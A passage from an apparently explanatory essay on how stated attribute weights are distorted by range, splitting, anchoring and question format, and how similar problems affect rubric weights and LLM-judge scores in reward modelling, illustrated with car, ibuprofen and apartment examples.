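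A second group of students received instructions that pushed them to change the ratio, and most of those who gave a usable answer lowered it. The experimenter's scores treated every extra mile per gallon as equally valuable, but the students may have been thinking about fuel bills. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3, so a driver thinking that way should give the wider range less weight.

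Von Nitzsch and Weber tested two methods of obtaining weights and found that people adjusted too little with both. According to Monat, the RSIs in their study ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Monat also lists a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler with the same mean and a range of 0.07 to 0.73. The reader who lowered the weight on reading time from 0.20 to 0.15 was therefore about as sensitive to range as the average participant.

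### The question makes a difference

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three kinds of question. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes one of the tasks, in which people weighted two features of a job. Starting salary ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and holiday ranged from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25 days. Doubling the holiday range should have doubled the weight of holiday relative to salary. When people rated importance, the relative weight did not increase, even though they could see the ranges.

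People adjusted their weights more with swing weighting and trade-off questions than with direct importance ratings, but neither method produced full adjustment. Monat gives Fischer's RSIs as 0.12 for direct importance, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. The next table applies these values to the ibuprofen example, assuming the reader keeps the ratio of errors to warnings at 5 to 3.

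| Type of question | RSI | Weight on reading time | Minutes an avoided error is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 0.200 | 0.6 |
| Direct importance | 0.12 | 0.184 | 0.7 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.112 | 1.2 |
| Trade-offs, lowest | 0.63 | 0.110 | 1.3 |
| Trade-offs, highest | 0.78 | 0.086 | 1.7 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.048 | 3.1 |

An RSI of 0.78 still roughly halves the value of an avoided error, even though it seems close to full adjustment. The distortion is smaller when a range grows. If the range of reading time went from one minute to five, the same reader with an RSI of 0.62 would value an avoided error at 4.5 minutes instead of 3.1. The calculation also extrapolates from Fischer's results, because the holiday task changed a range by a factor of two, not five.

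Fischer's explanation, which he called the value comparison hypothesis, is that weights respond more to the range when the question makes people compare gains on different attributes. Someone can call holiday "very important" without thinking about whether that means ten days or twenty, but cannot say what a gain of ten days is worth in salary without considering both. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, found the same division. Weights from AHP and from direct ratios of importance were significantly less sensitive to range than those from swing weighting and trade-offs. Lin also tried a "bottom-up" version of AHP, in which people compare the options before they weight the attributes, but it did not solve the problem.

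Asking for prices doesn't automatically solve the problem either. In a 1995 study by Jones-Lee and colleagues, which Baron describes, people said how much they would pay for car safety devices. On average, they offered only 20% more for a device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. The implied value per unit of risk reduction was therefore two and a half times as high for the smaller reduction as for the larger.

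### Do overall judgments avoid the problem?

Von Nitzsch and Weber found a smaller bias when they inferred weights by regression than when they asked for importance ratios. This supports using overall judgments, because a person who rates complete answers can react to the actual minutes and errors.

Jane Beattie and Baron tested overall ratings in six experiments in 1991. Monat counts the results as further evidence that people fail to adjust weights to the range, because attribute weights were insensitive to range in five of the six. Baron's own interpretation is nearly the opposite. He and Beattie had measured how much of one attribute made up for a given change in another, and this rate mostly stayed the same when the range changed.

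Baron's reading fits the theory better. An avoided error should be worth 3.125 minutes whether answers take between 1 and 6 minutes or between 2 and 3. When that rate stays constant, the weight for the full range changes in proportion to the range, as the rule requires. The confusion comes from the word "weight", which can mean the value of one unit or the value of the full range. The main exceptions in Beattie and Baron's results involved measures such as exam grades, whose meaning depends on how everyone else did, so people had good reason to consider the range.

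This result did not always hold. In 1994 Mellers and Cooke found range effects in overall ratings of apartments, even though distance from campus has an obvious meaning. Baron's own later experiments also made him more pessimistic. In one, 53 people considered buying a CD player or a television from shops that differed in price and travel time. Their overall ratings implied that an hour was worth about $44 when the range of prices was narrow and $46 when it was wide, so the range had almost no effect. But the implied value of an hour differed more than fourfold between the CD player and the television, which cost three times as much. People seemed to judge a saving as a proportion of the price.

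The same people also compared gains directly, as in swing weighting. When they compared a $10 saving on the CD player with an hour of travel, their answers implied a value of $15.54 an hour. When they compared a $20 saving with half an hour, the implied value rose to $24.06 an hour. Someone who ignored the ranges completely would have given a value four times as high the second time, so people adjusted substantially but not fully. For the television, the implied value rose from $25.83 to $56.47 an hour. Baron admits that this question was hard to understand, and he left out people who had clearly answered it backwards.

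In the next experiment, people either rated each of four purchases shown on one screen or compared the purchases in two pairs. The first two purchases set the range, and the last two tested its effect. People's ratings favoured the cheaper of the last two purchases when the prices on the screen covered a narrow range, and the one with less travel when the prices covered a wide range. The paired comparisons showed no such effect, perhaps because people considered only the two purchases in front of them. This may be an advantage of the paired comparisons that developers use to train reward models. However, people in this experiment were comparing electronics, and a long AI response is much harder to take in than a price and a travel time.

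### How an unadjusted weight picks the wrong car

Monat gives an example of how this can change a decision. A buyer choosing between three cars considers price by far the most important attribute.

| Attribute | Importance weight | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7 | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 0.1 | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 0.1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
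| Style (0–10) | 0.1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

On local scales, the best of the three cars on each attribute gets 10 and the worst gets 0. The Accord gets 0 for price and 10 for everything else, so it scores 3.0 with the importance weights. (Monat prints 0.3 by mistake.) The Saturn scores 4.08 and the Cavalier 7.0. The Cavalier wins because it is $200 cheaper than the Accord, although it is no better than either rival on any other attribute.

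When the buyer called price important, they were probably thinking of a larger difference than $200. Monat supposes a range of $8,000, from an excellent price of $12,000 to a terrible one of $20,000. On that scale, the Accord's advantages in fuel economy, performance and style are together worth about $900, so this buyer would give up $900 of benefits to save $200.

The next table shows what happens to the scores when the weights or the scales change.

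| Weights and scales | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights, local scales | 0.70 | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.00 |
| Partly adjusted (RSI of 0.62), local scales | 0.51 | 4.94 | 3.47 | 5.07 |
| Fully adjusted, local scales | 0.18 | 8.21 | 2.43 | 1.79 |
| Importance weights, global scales | 0.70 | 5.52 | 4.98 | 4.92 |

The Accord is best and the Cavalier worst on everything except price, so the choice between them depends only on whether price has more than half the total weight. It does when the buyer's RSI for price is below about 0.63. A buyer with Fischer's average result for swing weighting would therefore still choose the Cavalier, by a small margin.

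Monat chose the numbers to produce this result, combining a very large weight with a very narrow range. Mistakes this large are probably less common in practice. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, replacing the students' revised weights with correct ones changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases. The ranges had changed little in that experiment, and the flat maximum protects many decisions from moderate errors in the weights. But wrong weights matter more to someone who wants the trade-off itself, because the price they imply for avoiding an error can be badly wrong even when the best option is the same.

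### Local questions or fixed scales

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt proposed two ways to deal with the problem. An analyst can either drop the word "importance" and ask people to compare specific gains, or keep asking about importance and define the scales by a plausible range instead of the available options. Fischer came to favour the first approach and Monat the second.

The first approach uses swing or trade-off questions over the local range. For the ibuprofen answers, the analyst would ask how much the reader values saving one minute compared with removing four errors. This question is at least about the right quantities. Fischer also argued that local options may look almost identical on a very wide scale, which makes their differences hard to judge.

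The main objection is that people still adjust too little. Monat suggests that some find it uncomfortable to give a low weight to something they care about. An engineer comparing bridges that all greatly exceed the safety standard should give safety a low weight, because the remaining differences hardly matter, but this can feel like saying that safety hardly matters. Trade-off questions can also bias the weights. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) tested this with 336 people choosing apartments. Their weights shifted depending on whether every question involved the most important attribute or the least important one, and using both as reference points reduced the bias. Fischer also found that trade-off questions gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

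Another version of the trade-off question removes the fixed range. In a 1996 study that Baron describes, he and Greene asked people to name an amount of extra tax and a percentage loss of new parkland that they considered equally bad. Because people chose both amounts, they had no fixed range to ignore, and their answers were more consistent than answers to ordinary trade-off questions.

Monat keeps the importance weights and changes the scales. The analyst asks the buyer which price would be excellent and which would be terrible, then scores every car between those two points. These global scales can extend well beyond the range of the cars on offer. The last row of the table uses them, and the Accord wins with the original weight of 0.7 on price. The analyst can also add a fourth car later without starting again, as long as its price falls within the scale.

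Monat tested both approaches with 42 students and staff, using similar cars priced at about $23,000. With importance weights and global scales, the Accord came first and the Saturn ranked above the Cavalier in everyone's scores. With swing weights and local scales, the Accord still came first for all but one person, but the Cavalier ranked above the Saturn for six people. In a similar experiment with televisions, 23% of people gave swing weights that ranked the two weaker models in the "wrong" order. Their median swing weight for price was 0.32, compared with 0.10 among the others, which suggests that they had not allowed for the price difference being only $19.

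This is weaker support for global scales than it seems. Monat designed the experiments around situations in which local scales should do badly, and decided in advance which order was right. But someone who cares little about style could reasonably prefer the Cavalier, which is $100 cheaper than the Saturn. The global method was also almost certain to produce the expected order. With the typical scales in the car experiment, a buyer who spread weight evenly across the other attributes would have to give price nearly nine-tenths of the total weight for the Cavalier to beat the Saturn.

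A more basic objection is that global scales work only if people have those scales in mind when they judge importance. Monat thinks they do, perhaps subconsciously, but says researchers still have to verify this. People's scales differed widely, with the price they called terrible running from $22,000 to $60,000 and the one they called excellent from $10,000 to $22,000. If two buyers give price a weight of 0.4, but one has a range of $10,000 and the other $40,000, a saving of $1,000 counts four times as much for the first. This difference is correct only if each buyer meant the weight to apply to their own range. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than the others. Monat replies that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for the ends of their global scales.

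Analysts can also adjust the weights themselves. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt mention a 1977 project by Otway and Edwards on nuclear waste disposal, in which experts gave weights for ranges that were often much wider than those of the actual sites. The analysts recalculated the weights with the formula instead of asking the experts to revise them. For the ibuprofen answers, analysts would ask once about the range from 1 to 6 minutes and then calculate the weight for 2 to 3 minutes. This avoids adjusting by intuition, but the result still depends on the original weights and the shape of the value functions. For example, if the reader barely notices the difference between 2 and 3 minutes, the correct weight is even lower than 0.048.

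### A judge model with uneven scores

Yes-or-no rubrics seem to avoid range effects, because every criterion has the same range, from unmet to met. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a way to estimate weights from the prompt and the rubric alone, without looking at how much the answers differ. This is legitimate for yes-or-no criteria, which work like global scales. If every answer includes the necessary warnings, that criterion adds the same amount to every score and can't affect the ranking. But "unmet" can still cover a range of outcomes. An answer fails "contains no factual errors" whether it has one error or four, and the person setting the weight may be imagining either.

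The problem returns when a language model gives continuous scores. In the work by Fan and colleagues, each score is the log of the probability that the judge model answers "Yes" minus the log of the probability that it answers "No". The gap between the average scores of answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't is what they call the reward gain. For answer $i$ and criterion $k$, they write the score as

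$$D_{ik} = a_k + \Delta_k Y_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

Here $a_k$ is the average score of answers that don't meet the criterion, $\Delta_k$ is the gain, and $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if the answer truly meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the judge's deviation from its usual score for such an answer. When Mistral-7B was the judge, the gains on one dataset averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

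Suppose answer $i$ meets more of the $K$ criteria than answer $j$ and should therefore rank higher. With equal weights, the difference between their rewards has three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar{\Delta}(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{B} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{G} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{E}$$

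$S_i$ and $S_j$ are the numbers of criteria that the answers meet, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gain. $B$ is what the difference would be if all gains were equal and the judge made no random errors. $G$ is the effect of unequal gains, and $E$ is the effect of the residuals.

Suppose a rubric covers accuracy, brevity and safety warnings, and the judge's gains on them are 10, 18 and 32, an average of 20. One answer is accurate and brief but lacks the warnings, and a second has only the warnings. The first meets one more of the three criteria, so $B$ is 20/3, or about 6.7. But $G$ is −8, because the judge separates answers so sharply on warnings. If the residuals are zero, the total is about −1.3 and the judge wrongly prefers the second answer.

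Unequal gains can also help when the better answer meets the criteria with large gains. With Mistral-7B on the PointRubric dataset, the original scores correctly ranked 99.00% of pairs in which $G$ was positive and 86.44% of those in which it was negative. The obvious correction, dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, is the rescaling that lowered the share of perfectly ordered groups from 75.30% to 70.26%.

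Dividing by the gain removes $G$ but enlarges part of $E$. Suppose the judge's score is off by 5 points on both accuracy and warnings. Before rescaling, the two errors have the same effect. Afterward, the error on accuracy is 5/10, or half the value of meeting a criterion, while the error on warnings is 5/32, or about a sixth. So the criterion on which the judge separates answers least clearly contributes the most noise.

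Part of the drop may come from how Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores. When all the answers in a group met a criterion, or none did, they could not calculate a gain, so they left that criterion's scores unchanged. Random variation in those scores stayed on the original scale, where a typical gain is 22, while meeting any other criterion was worth 1. This happened for at least one criterion in 114 of the 417 PointRubric groups. The mismatch largely disappears when the scores are probabilities between 0 and 1. With those scores, equalising the gains still lowered accuracy, but only from 74.58% to 71.70%, and from 85.13% to 82.49% with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B. The effect therefore seems real but smaller than the main result suggests.

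Fan and colleagues' own remedy is to limit extreme scores. For each group of answers, they split the scores into a low cluster and a high one, take the median of each, and move any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. No criterion can then contribute more than the distance between the medians. This raised the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.30% to 77.22% with Mistral-7B, and from 84.89% to 85.37% with Qwen3.6-27B.

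They also tested PointRubric's official weights, which are 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. The correct ranking was the one these weights produce from the true labels, but applying them to the judge's scores gave less accurate rankings than equal weights in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. The differences were small, but they show that a developer can write down exactly the intended weights and still not get the intended trade-offs.

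### How far the comparison with people goes

A judge model's weights, like a car buyer's, have a definite meaning only together with the spread of the scores they multiply. A developer could make the same mistake as in the car example by scoring the shortest response in each batch 1 and the longest 0 while keeping the weight on brevity fixed. Brevity would then count as much when the responses differed by ten words as when they differed by a thousand.

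But the mistakes have different causes. The buyer fails to change a stated value when the outcomes change. With the judge model, the distortion comes from the scores and can occur even when the outcomes and the intended weights stay the same, so asking people better questions about trade-offs would not remove it.

The corrections differ too. An analyst who knows that the range is five minutes can rescale a weight exactly. A judge's scores are noisy, and a small gain may mean that the judge can't tell whether an answer meets the criterion, in which case giving that criterion less influence can improve the ranking. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) makes a similar case using the statistics of exams, where some questions separate strong and weak students better than others. Fixed rubric points generally give a noisier estimate of an answer's quality than coefficients that reflect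 how sharply each criterion separates good answers from bad ones.

That argument assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. If they represent different values, a criterion can be very important even if it is hard to judge. If a judge model is poor at detecting a missing warning about ibuprofen and blood pressure, a reward that favours the criteria the model judges well would give that warning less weight, however much it matters to the patient.

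## What else distorts stated weights?

Weights can also change when every range stays the same. They depend on how many attributes the analyst lists, how the analyst groups them, which numbers people like to use, and the form of the question.

### Splitting an attribute

In experiments, people tend to give an attribute more total weight when it is split into parts, which decision analysts call splitting bias. Suppose an analyst asks the first reader to weight only safety and reading time. Safety should get 0.8, the sum of the earlier weights on factual errors (0.5) and missing warnings (0.3). If the analyst then lists errors and warnings separately, their weights should still total 0.8, but splitting bias would tend to raise the total.

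In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) used value trees that divided three objectives into a total of three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree that had more detail. The effect appeared with several methods, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from holistic judgments. Weber and colleagues think that detail makes an attribute more noticeable and easier to bring to mind. That would explain why the effect was weaker with holistic judgments, since someone who rates a whole answer sees its errors and warnings however the analyst labels them.

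*Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviewed five studies of splitting. All five found that split and unsplit weights differed, and this bias appeared even when researchers had told participants to avoid it.

Pöyhönen objected that the early studies relied on group averages. In data from her own research, one objective had an average weight of 0.47 when it was undivided and 0.64 when it was divided into four of the six attributes on the list. But one person in that group gave it nearly the same weight both times, 0.77 and then 0.79. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) adds that averages across large groups tend towards equal weights. Both averages here are close to the 0.50 and 0.67 that equal weights would give.

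The average would not have risen if everyone had kept the same total for the objective, so at least some people's totals rose. But an average rise of 0.17 could mean that everyone's total rose by 0.17, or that a third of the people raised theirs by 0.5 and the rest did not change theirs.

Pöyhönen and two colleagues therefore looked at individuals in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*. Dividing an attribute raised its weight for some people and lowered it for others. The researchers suggest that the numbers people give mostly reflect how they rank the attributes and only partly how strongly they feel about them. The next table shows how this could raise or lower a weight. It assumes that the two readers of the ibuprofen answers each give 10 points to the least important attribute, 20 to the next and 30 to the one after that.

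| Reader | True weight on safety | Stated weight, undivided | Stated weight, split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader (errors 0.5, warnings 0.3, time 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Hurried reader (errors 0.3, warnings 0.3, time 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The first reader ranks both errors and warnings above reading time, so splitting safety into these two gives it 50 of the 60 points. The hurried reader ranks safety as a whole above time but time above either half, so the two halves get only 30 points between them. Neither reader has changed their mind. Methods that calculate weights from ranks alone, such as SMARTER, have the same fault even when people rank the attributes perfectly.

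Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, tried to correct the weights afterwards. They assume that people begin by dividing the weight equally within each part of the tree and then adjust too little towards their real preferences. In a simplified form for a single list of $n$ attributes, the idea is

$$w_{\text{stated}} = (1-a)\,\frac{1}{n} + a\,w_{\text{true}}$$

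Here $a$ is the share of the necessary adjustment that the person makes. If $a$ is 0.6 and the true weight on safety is 0.8, the person states 0.68 when safety is undivided. After safety is split in two, the weights they state for the parts add up to 0.747. An analyst who has both answers can recover $a$ and the true weight. The gap of 0.067 equals $(1-a)/6$, so $a$ is 0.6, and putting that into the first answer gives a true weight of 0.8.

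Jacobi and Hobbs asked employees of an electric utility to weight the environmental and economic effects of different ways to expand the power system. Each employee gave one set of weights from a single list and another through a value tree, and the differences between the two sets fitted the model. The correction is only as reliable as its assumptions, one of which is that people have a true weight before anyone asks. The example also shows that splitting can help, since both of the reader's answers are below 0.8 and the split brings the total closer to that value.

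### Weighting by levels

Analysts use value trees to keep the number of comparisons manageable, but using a tree also affects the weights. In *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models* (Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John, 1987), 37 non-experts evaluated nuclear power, coal, and a package of geothermal energy and conservation. Each person weighted the attributes both in a single list and level by level. Weighting level by level produced larger ratios between the high and low weights.

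Multiplying weights in a tree can spread them further apart than a single list would. Suppose someone never says that one thing is more than three times as important as another. In a single list, their largest weight is at most three times their smallest. In a tree with two groups of two attributes, they can give 0.75 to one group and 0.75 to one attribute within each group. Multiplying each group's weight by its attributes' weights gives final weights from 0.56 to 0.06, a ratio of nine to one. The tree is more accurate if the person's true ratio is nine to one, and the list is more accurate if it is three to one.

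In the same experiment, people who favoured different energy options still gave similar weights. A model built from those weights agreed best with the overall judgments of people who favoured conservation and generally contradicted the judgments of people who favoured nuclear power. Stillwell and colleagues suspected that people had given socially acceptable weights, had ignored the ranges, or both.

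Marttunen and colleagues looked for such biases in 61 real environmental and energy projects. For one test, they selected 23 projects that reported several sets of weights and had trees with branches of unequal size. In 71% of the 103 sets, the average weight per attribute was higher in the smallest branch than in the largest, a pattern they call asymmetry bias. If seven attributes matter equally and the tree puts two in one branch and five in the other, the second branch should get 2.5 times the weight of the first. Someone who gives the branches similar weights gives each attribute in the smaller branch too much weight.

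Detail has the opposite effect here from its effect in a single list, where extra attributes raise the total weight of their part of the tree. But the 71% doesn't prove that people made a mistake. An analyst may divide water quality into five measures and cost into two because water quality is harder to describe. If the two branches are equally important, the cost measures should have higher weights than the water quality measures.

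Some analysts have tried hiding the lower levels of the tree until people have weighted the main objectives, so that the amount of detail can't influence those weights. But people then weight broad labels such as "environment" without knowing exactly what would change. Marttunen and colleagues recommend starting at the bottom, where the ranges are easier to understand.

### Favourite numbers and even weights

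The habit of answering in round, evenly spaced numbers affects splitting and also helps to explain why SMART and swing weighting produce different weights for the same person. Pöyhönen proposes, as a topic for further research, that this habit and the rule that weights must sum to 1 may together explain many weighting biases, including the range effect.

Sun and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Jafar Rezaei compared people's answers with known weights. In that experiment, both SMART and swing weighting gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones. Rezaei's own best–worst method has people compare every attribute with both the most important one and the least important one. In a later study, it produced a wider spread of weights than SMART or swing weighting, which is the direction needed to correct this error.

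This compression resembles what decision analysts call equalising bias, the tendency to give everything the same weight. Most of the evidence for this bias comes from experiments in which people divide money or probabilities, and in one of them it was weaker among people with more expertise. Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of it in real projects. In 96 sets of weights for the main objectives, the highest weight averaged 0.43 and the lowest 0.15, and the weights were nearly equal in only 5% of the sets.

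That test could easily miss the bias because it checked for equal weights, not for a shift toward equality. Someone whose true weights are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 might state 0.43, 0.32 and 0.25. The stated weights are still unequal, but the ratio of the first to the last has fallen from 7 to 1.7. To detect this shift, researchers need the true weights, or at least a second measurement that doesn't have the same bias.

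Pöyhönen proposes that an analyst combine several methods, show people the results and discuss the contradictions with them. She tested part of this by teaching people how the weighting methods work, and their biases decreased. The groups were small, and she calls the findings very preliminary.

### Choosing, matching and the response scale

Even the ranking of two options can depend on the form of the question. In the road-safety experiment described earlier, people gave much more weight to saving more lives when they chose a programme than when they matched the two by filling in a missing number. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, established that the most important attribute generally counts for more in choosing than in matching, which is called the prominence effect.

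In the trade-off questions about the ibuprofen answers, the first reader set the reading time of answer D so that D was exactly as good as answer C, which is shorter but has one more error. If the analyst later asks the same reader to choose between the two, the prominence effect predicts a preference for D, because D is more accurate and accuracy matters most to this reader.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the comparison to other kinds of question. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or gave money values. Ratings fell in between. One explanation is that choosing prompts people to use a simple qualitative rule, such as taking the more accurate answer, while matching makes them work with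 quantities. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* offers another explanation, that people give the main attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. This explanation fits judgments of preference strength well, because they can involve numbers but still require people to tell the options apart.

The finding about strength of preference matters to developers as much as the one about choice. Asking annotators whether one response is "slightly better" or "much better" adds information, but it probably doesn't remove the extra emphasis on whichever attribute they consider most important. Trade-off questions would give that attribute less weight, but these experiments don't establish which weight is correct.

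An attribute also counts for more when people answer in the same units, an effect called scale compatibility. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky gave 77 students the 1986 market value, in dollars, and the 1987 profit rank of each of twelve large companies. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the others predicted its rank in market value. The students could win $75 for the most accurate predictions.

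The two groups had the same information and were predicting the same thing, but the 1986 market value had a relative weight of 0.64 in the dollar predictions and 0.32 in the rank predictions. For example, Chevron had the higher 1986 market value and Dow Chemical had the better profit rank. The dollar group therefore put Chevron ahead ($21.3 billion against $20.5 billion), while the rank group put Dow ahead (26th against 30th). Across all pairs with this kind of conflict, the dollar group favoured the company with the higher 1986 value 72% of the time, and the rank group did so 39% of the time.

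Part of the cause may be that people start from the number already in the right units and adjust it too little. Slovic and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict students' results in a history course from a letter grade in one subject and a class rank in another. People who predicted a history grade favoured the student with the better letter grade 58% of the time, compared with 42% for people who predicted a class rank. When other people only had to say which student would do better, by grade or by rank, the figures were 56% and 49%. The gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 7 but remained, so adjusting too little is probably only part of the explanation.

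Scale compatibility can also affect preferences, because people tend to give more weight to an attribute measured in the same units as their answer. Most people would rather have a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 than an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, but most also set a higher selling price on the second bet. The price is in dollars, so they give more weight to the size of the prize. This suggests a problem for both pricing out and trade-off questions. A reader who answers in minutes may give reading time too much weight and accept fewer extra minutes to avoid an error. An analyst could sometimes also ask the question in reverse, with the answer in errors, and compare the two exchange rates.

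### Starting points

Analysts can also influence people by suggesting a number. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, using a standard method for drawing value functions. They asked 320 people to imagine renting an apartment, with rents from €700 to €1,500 a month and commutes from 5 to 20 kilometres. The aim was to find each person's midpoint rent, where a drop from €1,500 to the midpoint is worth as much to that person as a drop from the midpoint to €700.

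The researchers first suggested two possible midpoints to each person, except in one group that got no suggestions. Each person then gave their own midpoint. The table shows the average midpoints on a scale from 0 (the lowest rent or distance) to 1 (the highest).

| Suggested midpoints | Rent | Commute | Value of a test apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
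| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Both high | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Answers after low and high suggestions differed by 0.07 for rent, or €56 on the full range. This effect was medium-sized, about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and the effect for commuting was somewhat smaller. The suggestions also affected the value of a complete apartment. Participants had already said that the test apartment was as good as two others worth exactly 0.5, so its value should have been 0.5 in every group. All five averages were significantly higher, so the suggestions were not the only source of error.

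Asking without any suggestion looks like the best remedy because it is the simplest. Giving one low and one high suggestion worked about as well, though the results for commuting were less clear. People who got no suggestion gave almost the same midpoints as those who got low ones, so most of the distortion came from the high suggestions. The task was also difficult. The researchers excluded 84 of the 404 people who completed the questionnaire because they gave figures outside the range or the same figure for every point on the curve.

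The same questionnaire provided the data for the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Sun and colleagues varied the reference attribute in trade-off questions. To answer these questions, people improve an attribute from its worst level until two options seem equally good, and they may stop too soon.

| Reference attribute in every question | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
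| Most important | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Least important | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Both, combined | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The average shifts were modest, but one person's weight on the middle attribute changed by 0.66. Using both reference attributes gave intermediate weights for the top two attributes. This is weak evidence that those weights are accurate, because a calculation that fits both sets of answers is likely to produce weights between those from each set alone.

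### Overlapping criteria in a rubric

Rubrics have a problem that looks like splitting bias. *Not All Criteria Matter* points out that if every criterion has the same weight, a property described by several criteria gets credit more than once. For example, we could score two new answers to the ibuprofen question with a short rubric that gives one point per criterion. Answer P only tells the man to ask his doctor. Answer Q explains the risk and suggests paracetamol, but doesn't mention a doctor.

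| Criterion | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to consult a doctor or pharmacist | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends professional advice before taking ibuprofen | 1 | 0 |
| Directs the user to a qualified clinician | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 3/5 | 2/5 |

The first three criteria reward the same sentence, so referring the man to a doctor counts three times as much as explaining the risk. If one criterion replaces the three, P scores 1/3 and Q scores 2/3, and the ranking reverses.

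This duplication is built into the rubric, whereas splitting bias arises in a person's answers. Even a judge model that applies the rubric perfectly will count the referral three times. The two problems can also combine if a physician sets a weight for each of the five criteria. The physician would have to divide the referral's weight among three criteria, and the experiments on splitting suggest that many people wouldn't reduce each weight enough.

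Minor criteria can add up in a similar way even when they don't overlap. In three of the projects that Marttunen and colleagues studied, each with 17 to 27 attributes, the five to eight least important together weighed as much as the most important. The participants may have wanted this, but a long rubric can easily produce it by accident.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives two tests for redundancy. The first is whether separate criteria provide different information or reward the same property again. The second is whether removing a criterion would change anything except the allocation of points. Criteria can be related without being redundant by either test. For instance, code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but the two criteria measure different things. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't reduce weights just because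 two criteria are correlated. Good medical answers may tend to be both accurate and clear, but a patient can value each quality separately.

One remedy is to fix the weight of each category in advance. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, does this with 129 criteria. Adding checks to a category then divides its weight among more criteria without changing the total. In the ibuprofen rubric, each of the three referral criteria would get a third of the category's weight, which restores the correct ranking if the three properties matter equally. But someone still has to choose the category weights. The finance experts who set them for *MBABench-2.0* relied on their own judgment, so their weights could have the same faults as other weights that people set level by level.

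*Rubric Dropout* (2026) deals with duplicates during training by randomly leaving out some criteria each time, so that a model can't rely too heavily on any of them. If each of the three referral criteria has an independent 50% chance of being absent, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping them together raises this to 50%. But when the group is present, all three still count, so the referral keeps its triple credit relative to the other criteria.

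*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) is more cautious and removes only criteria with identical wording. Its method uses language models to write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles. Similar criteria from different roles may indicate that the property is important, and using a model to merge them could introduce new biases. These are reasonable concerns, but repetition is a crude measure of importance. Three roles might mention a doctor because it matters most, or because it is the most obvious thing to say about any medical question.

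## What do consistency checks show, and do they improve the weights?

Many of these distortions make people contradict themselves, so an analyst can look for them by asking for the same judgment in more than one way. The five main checks detect different faults.

The simplest consistency check is to repeat a question once the person has had time to forget the first answer. A different answer means random error or a change of mind. The check can't detect a fixed bias, which affects both answers equally. For example, someone who always picks whichever medical answer comes first will look perfectly reliable unless the analyst reverses the order within each pair the second time.

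Comparing people's rankings with their numbers tests whether they use the numbers as the method assumes. If the reader says that supplying both warnings matters more than cutting the reading time, but gives the warnings 40 points and the time 60, at least one of those answers is wrong. This check is easy to pass, though, because 11 points for the warnings and 10 for the time fit the ranking as well as 30 and 10 do, even though the two pairs imply very different trade-offs.

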